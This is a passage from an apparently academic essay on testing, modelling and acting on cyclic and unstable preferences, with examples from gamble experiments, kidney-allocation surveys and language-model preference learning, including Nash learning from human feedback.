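The arithmetic is the same if the three orders belong to three different people, which is the voting paradox Condorcet described in 1785. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) applies this paradox to an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. One explanation for the pooled choices is that people have different transitive orders and each chooses their preferred snack 87 per cent of the time. A cycle in a survey's pooled answers is therefore no evidence that any respondent has cyclic preferences.

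### The triangle inequality test

Mixtures of transitive orders can't produce every pattern of choices. If a person's answers always come from some transitive order, then

0 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

To see why, take a single order and score each statement 1 if it is true of that order and 0 if it is false. If a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the first two statements is true, the sum is 1 or 0, depending on the third. If neither is true, c is above b and b is above a, so all three terms are 0. The sum is 0 or 1 for every order, so its average over orders lies between 0 and 1.

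The mixture in the table gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. The answers of someone who always followed that cycle would give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which fails. Five gambles produce 20 such conditions. For up to five alternatives, the conditions are also sufficient, so some mixture of transitive orders can reproduce any choice probabilities that satisfy them all.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants. Six had choice proportions outside the limits, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them. For example, the first participant's proportions for gambles a, d and e give 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit, but 20 answers per pair are too few to rule out chance. Regenwetter and colleagues also report an earlier reanalysis, which found that Tversky's original test used the wrong statistical distribution and that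 only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the correct one.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. The students chose between gambles within three sets: Tversky's gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, other cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles with prizes such as film rentals. Each student answered every question 20 times. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two significantly violated the inequalities, both from the same student. Chance alone could produce that many at the 5 per cent level. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it detected 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated violations.

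### Objections to the test

In all the simulated cases, the choice probabilities broke the inequalities, but Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that cyclic preferences can also satisfy them. Suppose a respondent answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and in the other 34 she has the opposite cycle. The sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, so she passes, although her preferences are cyclic in every round. Her choice proportions are almost the same as those of the respondent with three transitive orders, so no test based only on proportions can tell them apart.

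The test can also wrongly classify people with transitive preferences as intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues describe someone who chooses a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time each, but a over c only 70 per cent of the time, which no mixture of transitive orders can produce. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) shows that a person who always has the order abc would produce the same percentages by making mistakes on 10, 10 and 30 per cent of the respective questions.

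Researchers also dispute the statistics, which treat each answer as an independent draw. Birnbaum reanalysed the 18 students' answers and found that for 15 of them, rounds further apart agreed less, as they would if preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) object that his later tests of independence have unknown error rates and do not replicate within participants.

Birnbaum instead asks each question twice in a session and attributes any disagreement between the two answers to error. If a person errs with probability e each time, her answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement in 18 per cent of cases implies an error rate of 10 per cent. With an error rate for each question, he can estimate how often people truly have each pattern of preferences, including the cyclic ones. The method assumes that true preferences stay the same within a session, but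 they may change between sessions.

### How common true cycles are

Birnbaum also finds the evidence for cycles in Tversky's gambles weak, so the disagreement over methods matters less there. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) retested modified versions of the gambles with 327 participants and prizes a hundred times larger. They estimated that about 1 per cent of participants had truly cyclic preferences in the trio they analysed.

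They also found evidence against the threshold rule itself. Under that rule, if two gambles are equal on some feature, that feature cannot affect the choice. Yet 95 per cent of people preferred a gamble paying $4.25 or $3.25 to one paying $7.25 or $1.25 when each had a 5 per cent chance of paying its larger prize. When that chance was 95 per cent for both, only 7 per cent preferred the first gamble.

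Other gambles produce more cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used trios such as these, in which each gamble pays one of three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are played separately, X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. A person who always chooses the gamble more likely to win will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern. Birnbaum reanalysed the data from their 100 participants and attributed 11 per cent of preference patterns to this cycle and 18 per cent to the opposite one, which choosing the more likely winner doesn't explain.

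Birnbaum then used the same design to find out whether many people have such cycles occasionally or a few have them consistently. He asked 22 people each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. This is some of the best evidence for cycles in individuals, because Birnbaum had criticized earlier claims and his study allows for both error and changes of mind. But the sample is small, and the gambles were designed to produce cycles.

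In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to separate real cycles from those caused by noise. People tend to decide slowly and make the most mistakes when they are close to indifferent, so a cycle caused by noise should usually include a slow choice. In a first tally of two existing data sets, 11 and 14 per cent of all possible cycles occurred and were made up entirely of fast choices. The typical participant accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better chances, then took a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which is the reverse of Tversky's pattern.

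The researchers consider their evidence conclusive. The tally alone doesn't settle the question, because a respondent who switches between firmly held rankings could also answer quickly every time. Their formal method, which combines response times with choice frequencies, is meant to rule this out, but it works only if stronger preferences produce faster answers. The percentages are of possible cycles, not of people, so they don't contradict the estimate of 1 per cent.

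Recent studies of less contrived choices find few cycles. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), participants compared ways of dividing a budget, and 69 of 76 gave transitive answers in every group of questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who guesses at random on three pairs gives transitive answers three-quarters of the time. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) finds that the rate of violations due to transitivity averages 7.7 per cent in household choices.

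Stable cycles therefore seem to be rare in ordinary choices, but a substantial minority of people may sometimes have them when researchers design the alternatives to produce them. None of these experiments asked about patients, so the rate for kidney allocation is unknown. Freedman and colleagues' survey could reveal cyclic answers, but it didn't repeat questions, so researchers couldn't tell which cycles were preferences and which were mistakes.

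## Fitting and acting on cyclic answers

When answers form a cycle, researchers still have to fit a model to them and recommend a patient to receive a kidney. They face the same difficulty whether the cycle comes from one person's preferences or from a mixture of orders. Suppose respondents comparing three kidney patients choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each 90 per cent of the time.

### What one utility scale does to a cycle

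Researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. At those utilities, the expected number of times each alternative is chosen equals the observed number. If the survey asked each question 100 times, respondents chose a 90 times against b and 10 times against c, or 100 times out of 200 in total. The totals for b and c are the same. Equal utilities reproduce all three totals, so the fit gives the patients equal utility and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, just as it would if respondents had tossed a coin for each answer.

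This result depends on asking about every pair equally often. Suppose the survey asked the first two questions 100 times each but compared a with c only 20 times.

| Choice | Times asked | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 100 | 90% | 74% |
| b over c | 100 | 90% | 74% |
| a over c | 20 | 10% | 89% |

The fit now ranks a first and c last. It predicts that respondents will choose a over c 89 per cent of the time, but they chose c nine times out of ten. If the survey had instead neglected the comparison of b with c, the same respondents' answers would have produced the ranking c, a, b. In both cases, the top-ranked patient is the one who lost the neglected comparison.

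Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result behind this example. With enough data, a Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average mismatch between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often the survey asked about it. These weights don't matter if the model is correct, because the same utilities fit every pair, but if the model is wrong, they partly determine the ranking.

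### Testing whether a utility scale fits

A researcher can check for this problem before trusting a ranking. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests for studies in which each comparison yields a number, such as how strongly the respondent prefers one alternative. Suppose that on average respondents prefer a to b by 4 points, b to c by 4 and c to a by 1. The utilities that best fit these averages by least squares are 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c. They imply that respondents prefer a to b by 1, b to c by 1 and a to c by 2, each 3 points away from the observed average.

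The basic test squares these misses, multiplies each square by the number of answers about that pair, and adds up the results. The researcher then simulates how large the total would be if a utility scale were correct and noise caused all the misses. In a simulation with 30 alternatives, ten comparisons of each pair and two overlapping cycles, the test detected the problem 82 per cent of the time. Kendall and Smith's standard 1940 test, which counts the trios that form cycles, detected it 8 per cent of the time.

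That simulation used 4,350 answers, far more than one respondent will give. The test also requires comparisons that form closed loops. If respondents compare a with b and b with c but never a with c, some set of utilities fits their average answers perfectly, whatever they would have said about a and c. The researcher also needs to estimate the noise, usually by repeating questions. Without repeats, nobody could run such a test on an individual participant in Freedman and colleagues' survey.

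For plain choices between two options, Singh and Davidov sketch a version that worked in preliminary simulations, but they do not consider it fully satisfactory. They apply the tests to basketball results but not to human preferences. A single strength score per team failed to fit any of nine NBA seasons at the 5 per cent level.

### Splitting answers into a ranking and a cycle

The three misses of 3 points are the cyclic part of the answers. An earlier paper by Singh and Davidov (2024), *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, builds on a mathematical result that any set of numbers from paired comparisons splits in exactly one way into a ranking part, which utilities can produce, and a cyclic part at right angles to it.

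| Comparison | Average answer | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| b over c | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| c over a | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Utility differences always sum to zero around a loop. With three alternatives, (u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c)) + (u(c) − u(a)) = 0, so the sum of the answers around the loop must come from the cyclic part. Here the sum is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, or 3 for each pair, and subtracting 3 from each answer leaves the ranking part.

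Answers can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. If the cyclic part in the table were 1 instead of 3, respondents would prefer a to b by 2, b to c by 2 and a to c by 1. Those preferences are transitive, but no utilities fit them, because the first two differences would require a to be better than c by 4. A researcher can therefore reject the utility scale without showing that anyone's preferences form a cycle.

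The split needs many more numbers as alternatives are added. For K alternatives, the ranking part takes K − 1 numbers and the cyclic part takes (K − 1)(K − 2)/2. That would be 7 and 21 numbers for Freedman and colleagues' eight patients. With four or more alternatives, different combinations of three-way cycles can add up to the same cyclic part, so Singh and Davidov look for the combination with the fewest cycles.

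*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) applies the split to the log-odds of choices, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing one alternative divided by the probability of choosing the other. A 90 per cent choice has log-odds of about 2.2, so the cycle at the start of this section has a ranking part of zero and a cyclic part of 2.2 on every pair. For each pair, the model adds the utility gap, a cyclic term and the effects of the pair's known features, then converts the sum into a probability with the logistic formula. The prior keeps most cyclic terms close to zero, and a term becomes large only when the data strongly support it. The output includes the probability that the alternatives can be ranked.

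Fitting a Bradley-Terry model first and treating the remainder as cyclic would not give the same answer. Okahara and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry fit to choices may not recover the ranking part, even when every pair appears equally often in the survey.

In a simulation with ten alternatives and 20 comparisons of each pair, the new model's 95 per cent intervals for the log-odds contained the true value 92 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model. This comparison favours the new model because it also generated the data. The applications to real data involve animals. In 10,693 fights among ten canaries, the cyclic part made up about 43 per cent of the squared size of the log-odds. Some of the cyclic part arose because males usually beat females, but females tended to beat their own mates.

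The model is easy to interpret because each part has a definite meaning, but it needs a lot of data. If nobody has compared two alternatives, the answers can't determine the cyclic term between them, and the model has to extrapolate. This is a serious limitation for a survey with thousands of possible patients. Nobody has yet shown that the model has an advantage on human answers.

### Models with several dimensions

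Another way to represent cycles is to give each alternative a position in a multidimensional space. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes an early version by Causeur and Husson that places the alternatives on a plane. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) generalises the idea by assuming that a few dimensions account for most of the table of choice probabilities.

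Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, start from a recent member of this family, the *general preference model*. In two dimensions, write a's position as (x_a, y_a) and b's as (x_b, y_b). The log-odds of choosing a over b can then be

s(a, b) = x_a y_b − y_a x_b

Swapping a and b reverses the sign, as it should. If both points lie at distance r from the origin, s(a, b) equals r² times the sine of the angle from a round to b. The 90 per cent cycle can be reproduced by placing a, b and c 120 degrees apart on a circle centred on the origin. The sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87, so a radius of about 1.6 gives log-odds of 2.2 for each pair.

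The same circle shows what the two-dimensional model cannot do. An alternative beats only those in the half-circle that starts at its own position, and no half-circle contains three evenly spaced points. A fourth patient who was better than a, b and c in every respect would therefore have nowhere to go. Huang and colleagues prove that extra dimensions help with some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles that leave no room for such a patient. Their own model adds a utility back in:

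s(a, b) = u(a) − u(b) + x_a y_b − y_a x_b

The fourth patient can now have a utility high enough to outweigh any cyclic term.

On cycles that the researchers constructed to test it, this model learned faster and became more accurate than the general preference model. They also tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that pick the best of several responses written by language models. Built on a small language model, it scored 57.6 per cent, against 56.4 for the general preference model and 55.9 for Bradley-Terry. Built on a larger one, it scored 71.0, against 70.1 for both of the others. These gains are small. In one version of the larger model, removing a constraint that the researchers had included for good theoretical reasons raised the score by 0.6 points. The benchmark also mostly tests whether a model can recognise a correct or safe response, so a higher score doesn't show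 that people's preferences contain cycles or that the model captured them.

Positions are harder to interpret than utilities. Rotating every point around the origin leaves all the scores unchanged, so the axes mean nothing by themselves, and a hospital could not use them to tell how much a year of waiting counts. The model also does not fully separate the ranking from the cyclic part. Full separation requires the positions to average zero, but in one fitted model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), and the researchers accept that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

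### Choosing when every alternative loses to another

A model that represents the cycle correctly still doesn't tell the hospital what to do. Whichever patient it picks, respondents would choose a particular other patient nine times out of ten. One solution is a lottery. Give each patient a one-third chance, and compare the lottery with always picking a, counting a draw of a as half a win. The lottery's average result is

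1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5

because respondents choose b over a 10 per cent of the time and c over a 90 per cent. The calculation for b and c is the same. No fixed choice beats the lottery on average, and so no other lottery does either, since its result is an average over fixed choices.

When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the lottery needs to give the patients unequal chances. Suppose respondents choose a over b 90 per cent of the time, b over c 70 per cent and c over a 60 per cent. Each patient's chance is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds one half. These margins are 0.2 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c, so the chances are 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Bradley-Terry would rank a first, because a has the best overall record. The lottery favours c, because c beats a and loses only to b, whom the lottery picks least often.

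John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of alternatives. If one alternative beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, but Bradley-Terry may rank another first. Suppose respondents choose patient a over patient b 60 per cent of the time, a over c 60 per cent of the time, and b over c 95 per cent of the time. The lottery gives the kidney to patient a, because he beats both of the others. But in a survey that asked each question 100 times, respondents would have chosen b 135 times and a only 120 times, so Bradley-Terry would rank b first.

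Small changes in close comparisons can have large effects on the lottery. In the uneven cycle, if respondents chose c over a in 49 per cent of answers instead of 60, then a would beat both of the others and c's chance would fall from 4/7 to zero. A researcher with 20 answers about that pair could not reliably tell 49 per cent from 60.

A more basic objection to using a lottery for kidneys is that it treats the cycle as the respondent's settled view. If the cycle arose because she ignored small differences in survival, she might resolve it on reflection, and the hospital would have left to chance a question she could have answered. Okahara and colleagues summarize preferences more cautiously. They sort alternatives into blocks and rank one block above another only if the evidence supports every comparison between an alternative in the first and one in the second. Three patients in a strong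 cycle would form a single block, and the hospital would have to choose between them on other grounds.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A lottery is a more natural solution for a language model, which already draws each response at random from a probability distribution. In the usual form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit Bradley-Terry utilities to their choices, and training makes high-utility responses more likely. In 2023 Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which works without utilities. As Huang and colleagues explain, it compares two language models by the probability that a response from one beats a response from the other. It then looks for the model with the best worst-case result:

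max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here π and π′ are the two models' distributions over responses. The solution is the unbeaten lottery, with responses in place of patients. It is called a Nash equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing only its own distribution.

Later methods approach the equilibrium through *self-play*. In each round, training raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the model's current ones. In a three-way cycle, a model that favours response a would shift towards c, then b, then back to a. The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the models across rounds, so the last model may still favour one response.

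Huang and colleagues use their separation of ranking from cycle to guide this process. In round t they multiply the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the first round ignores cycles and later rounds gradually give them more weight. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to instructions, from 43.0 to 44.75 per cent. With the larger one, the version without the schedule did slightly better at one stage on another test. Language models judged the responses in both tests. The researchers checked such judgments against human ones, but did not show that the human preferences contained cycles, so the improvement may have another cause.

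### Several orders behind one set of answers

If a cycle comes from switching between transitive orders, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models may describe the answers better than a cyclic term. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) investigate this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven language models because they can be asked the same question many times. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about all 1,225 pairs in four wordings, with the items in both orders, and sampled the answers repeatedly.

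They first tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. Any model with one utility per item and independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition. In nearly all cases, the answers violated it by more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

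Preference noise can also violate the condition, so a violation does not rule it out. The earlier respondent whose weights vary chooses ten more years of life over four more years of waiting 64 per cent of the time, and one extra year of life over none 98 per cent of the time. The condition therefore requires her to choose eleven more years of life over four more years of waiting at least 98 per cent of the time, but she does so only about 70 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate correlated noise from a mixture. But some of the language models' answers formed cycles, which preference noise produces only by chance. For example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

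The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five orders, each with its own utilities and rate of random guessing. In most cases, the mixture predicted answers to held-out pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The researchers did not compare the mixture with a model that has cyclic terms, so the result doesn't show which explanation of the cycles is better.

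A good fit with several separate orders doesn't show that the orders represent different values. Four of the seven models also needed several orders for city populations, where there is a correct answer. One model placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two of its orders and forty-first in another. In synthetic tests, the method recovered up to four orders well but did worse with five, so the estimate of 4.9 orders for one model on the car dilemmas is less reliable.

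The researchers also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine and found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common orders. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, prioritises protecting children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26 per cent, prioritises protecting doctors and executives. But the data combine answers from many people, each of whom may have held one order throughout. The reported gains in prediction are also for language models rather than people.

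## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

To find out whether one respondent switches between views, a researcher has to ask her the same question more than once. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, which surveyed people about beach erosion three times in six months, notes that most studies of this kind collect answers only once, so researchers can't test how much the answers would vary.

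### Two measures of stability

*Response stability* is the share of times a respondent gives her most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. If she chooses between patients A and B ten times and picks A eight times, her response stability is 80 per cent. With two options, the measure can't fall below 50 per cent, and it slightly overstates the stability of erratic respondents. Someone who tossed a coin on each of 20 presentations would score 59 per cent on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

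*Model stability* is the agreement between models fitted to the same respondent's answers from different sessions. The researcher fits one model to Monday's answers and another to Tuesday's, uses both to predict which patient the respondent would choose in a large set of comparisons, and counts how often the predictions match. This measure uses all of the respondent's answers, including those to questions that appeared only once.

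A survey given once, with one answer per question, can't show whether a respondent would give the same answers again, or whether a model fitted to the new answers would match the first. Repeating a question within the session helps only partly, because respondents may remember their first answer, and it can't reveal changes from one day to the next.

A person with stable preferences can still give different answers to the same question. The respondent from the earlier section, whose utilities for two patients differ by 0.2, picks A 55 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. If we ask her twice, she gives the same answer only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), even though her utilities stay the same. The assumption of stable preferences fails only if the utilities change, which is harder to establish than a change in answers.

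### Ten sessions of kidney questions

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the source of the kidney question at the start, measured both kinds of stability. The researchers invited participants to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients from left to right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only the participants who gave at least 300 answers: 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

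They chose three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. The table shows one easy pair and all three controversial ones from the second study.

| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 years, 2 elderly dependents, waited 5 years, can work 30 hours, normal weight | Gains 5 years, no dependents, waited 3 years, can work 40 hours, overweight | 99% | 99% |
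| Gains 25 years, 2 dependents, waited 5 years, 10 hours, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 dependent, waited 7 years, 30 hours, overweight | 63% | 86% |
| Gains 10 years, 1 dependent, waited 5 years, 20 hours, underweight | Gains 20 years, no dependents, waited 3 years, 40 hours, obese | 53% | 86% |
| Gains 5 years, no dependents, waited 7 years, 20 hours, normal weight | Gains 10 years, 2 dependents, waited 3 years, 30 hours, obese | 72% | 88% |

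The other two easy pairs also scored above 99 per cent. In the first study, only one pair really divided the participants, and its stability was 90 per cent. Individual scores on the controversial pairs varied from 50 to 100 per cent, and only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs.

A survey run only once is less reliable than a stability of 86 per cent might suggest. If a respondent departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time, independently each time, Birnbaum's formula for repeated questions implies that her answers in two administrations will disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24 per cent. The figure for the whole group is somewhat lower because stability varied so much between participants. Some never change their answers, and even those with a stability near 50 per cent give different answers at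 most half the time. With the spread that the researchers report, the average is about 20 per cent.

Instability can also change which patient the majority favours. Suppose 52 per cent of respondents usually choose B, but do so only 80 per cent of the time, while the other 48 per cent usually choose A and do so 95 per cent of the time. In a single survey, 56 per cent would choose A (0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.20), and surveying more people wouldn't remove this error.

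### Which questions people answer inconsistently

There is little evidence that carelessness explains the changed answers. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they reversed their choice on fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated questions, so few of the changes were slips that they noticed. Excluding quick answers did not raise stability either. Across all six pairs in the second study, stability was 93 per cent for all answers and 92 per cent for those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. For the third pair in the table, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds.

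Participants almost always repeated their answer to the first pair in the table, where most features favour the same patient, whereas the other three pairs involve a trade-off. All four pairs differ on all five features, so the number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much of the variation in stability.

The results fit better with the idea that participants changed their answers when the choice was close. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each participant's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with a larger gap gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including the repeated ones, and splitting those evenly would pull the fitted gap towards zero. A later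 study, described below, estimated the gap using only the questions it didn't repeat and found the same association.

A respondent's answers to close calls reveal the most about how she trades one feature against another, but they are also among her least repeatable. An elicitation program that seeks out close calls will therefore collect many answers she might not give again.

### How much model instability is estimation error

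To measure model stability, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, mainly using random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Two models of the same participant agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. But 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly, so two models would disagree somewhat even if the participant had not changed.

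The researchers therefore wrote, as a control, a fixed rule for an imaginary respondent who gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by years of life, and so on. They applied the rule to the same questions that each participant had seen and fitted models to the resulting answers session by session.

| Models compared (random forests) | First study | Second study |
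|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different participants, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

In the second study, models of the same participant disagreed on 20.4 per cent of pairs, and models of the fixed rule disagreed on 11.4 per cent. The method would therefore produce more than half as much apparent instability even for a respondent who never changed and never erred. With logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, it would produce about 60 per cent as much.

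The researchers take the remaining 9 points as evidence that participants changed their way of deciding between sessions. That doesn't follow, because the imaginary respondent not only keeps the same rule but also answers without noise. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers is less accurate, and less accurate models agree with each other less often. If we treat the models' mistakes as independent, the control figure implies that each model misjudges the fixed rule on about 6 per cent of pairs. Noise that raised this to between 11 and 12 per cent would account for the whole gap, even if participants' way of deciding never changed. The imaginary respondent's rule also depends mostly on waiting time, which may make it easier to learn than a rule that weighs five features. A fairer comparison would give her fixed weights and enough noise to match the response stability of the real participants.

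The table understates how much more people agree with their own models than with those of strangers. The difference appears to be only about 6 points, but the researchers fitted the strangers' models (bottom row) to all of a participant's sessions and people's own models (top row) to one session each. The strangers' models were therefore based on up to ten times as much data and had less estimation error.

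### A larger study with four groups of respondents

Several of the same researchers ran a larger version, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They described patients by eight features and repeated six pairs twice in each of up to five sessions, held about two days apart. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent depending on the pair. It was lowest where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

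They corrected model stability for the agreement that two models would reach by chance. If both models pick the left-hand patient half the time, chance alone gives 50 per cent agreement, so 80 per cent agreement becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between two sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This correlation is weak, but it is better evidence of real change than the comparison with the fixed rule. Estimation error and random mistakes would also make two sessions disagree, but that disagreement should not grow with the time between sessions unless participants became more or less careful as the study went on.

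Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, with growing reliance on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same trend, starting from more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with little change |
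| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, whose importance shifts between sessions |

These patterns are plausible, but a median split always labels about half the participants unstable, however stable the sample is. It also puts two nearly identical people in different groups if they fall on opposite sides of the median. The split uses a measure of model stability that is summed over successive pairs of sessions, so the sum has four terms for someone who completed five sessions and two for someone who completed three. The researchers mention no adjustment for the number of sessions, and without one, leaving early would by itself make a participant look unstable.

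The evidence for shifting importance has a similar weakness. The researchers add up the squared changes in each feature's importance from session to session, and report that this total rises steeply over time in the least stable group. But a running total of squares can't fall, and weights estimated from 60 noisy answers will differ between sessions even if the respondent's own weights don't change. The rise is therefore informative only in comparison with the other groups, and random answers would also make it steeper. Participants in this group answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which also suggests random answering.

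Instability made people harder to predict. A Bradley-Terry model that used a neural network to compute utilities, trained separately for each participant, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model in all four groups. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because if a respondent gives her usual answer to a question 80 per cent of the time, a model that sees only the question can't predict her answer correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

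Noise alone would keep a model's error rate level over time, so a rising error rate suggests something besides noise. In the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training for models trained on the first, third or fourth session. For models trained on the second session, the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase is modest. For models trained on the first session, the regression implies that error rises by about 4 percentage points when the number of questions since training grows twentyfold.

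The sample may also make people look more consistent than they are. Of 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed three sessions and only 132 completed all five. Those who kept returning to answer 60 questions about kidneys for $12 an hour were probably more patient than the rest. The patients in the questions were also imaginary, and we can't tell from either study whether a doctor who had to explain her choice to a family would think harder and answer more consistently, or would find the close calls even more difficult.

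### Stability in other surveys

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether he should. When they asked again 6 to 8 days later, between 8 and 20 per cent of participants, depending on the dilemma, had switched sides of the scale, with an average of 14 per cent. Those who switched moved 3.6 points on average, so small shifts around the midpoint were rare.

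The 14 per cent figures for the dilemmas and the kidneys are on different scales. For the dilemmas, 14 per cent of answers differed between the two administrations, which corresponds to people departing from their usual answer about 8 per cent of the time. The kidney participants departed from their usual answer about 14 per cent of the time on controversial pairs. The dilemmas also offered a neutral midpoint, and about one answer in nine moved onto or off it, so some people who would have switched sides in a forced choice could choose the midpoint instead.

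Researchers in health and environmental economics have more experience with retests. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, summarise three health studies and add their own survey about wind farms in central Germany.

| Survey | Options | Time between | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for knee injuries, students | 2 | 2 weeks | 86% |
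| Social services, people over 60 | 2 | 11 to 60 days | 82% |
| Arthritis medication, patients | 2 | 4 months | 76% and 87% |
| Wind farms, local residents | 3 | 11 months | 59% |

The wind farm survey offered three options, so chance agreement is closer to a third than a half. If all options were equally popular, the correction used above would give 0.39 for wind farms and 0.72 for knee injuries. Chance agreement therefore doesn't explain the gap, though the longer interval may explain some of it. *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay* (Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues, 2014) reports another environmental survey, in which people repeated 57 per cent of their choices after a year.

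Low agreement also has causes other than time. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents could choose one of two services or neither, and only 58 per cent gave the same answer when asked a question again. *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated choices between gambles that each person valued almost equally, and 71 per cent of the answers matched.

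On the controversial kidney questions, respondents asked twice would give the same answer about 80 per cent of the time. This is close to the health results, even though the researchers had picked those questions because they divide people. These comparisons give no reason to think that moral preferences are much less stable than preferences about knee treatment. The case for special concern rests on the consequences, since losing a kidney because of someone's passing mood is worse for a patient than buying the wrong snack is for a shopper.

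### Telling a change of mind from noise

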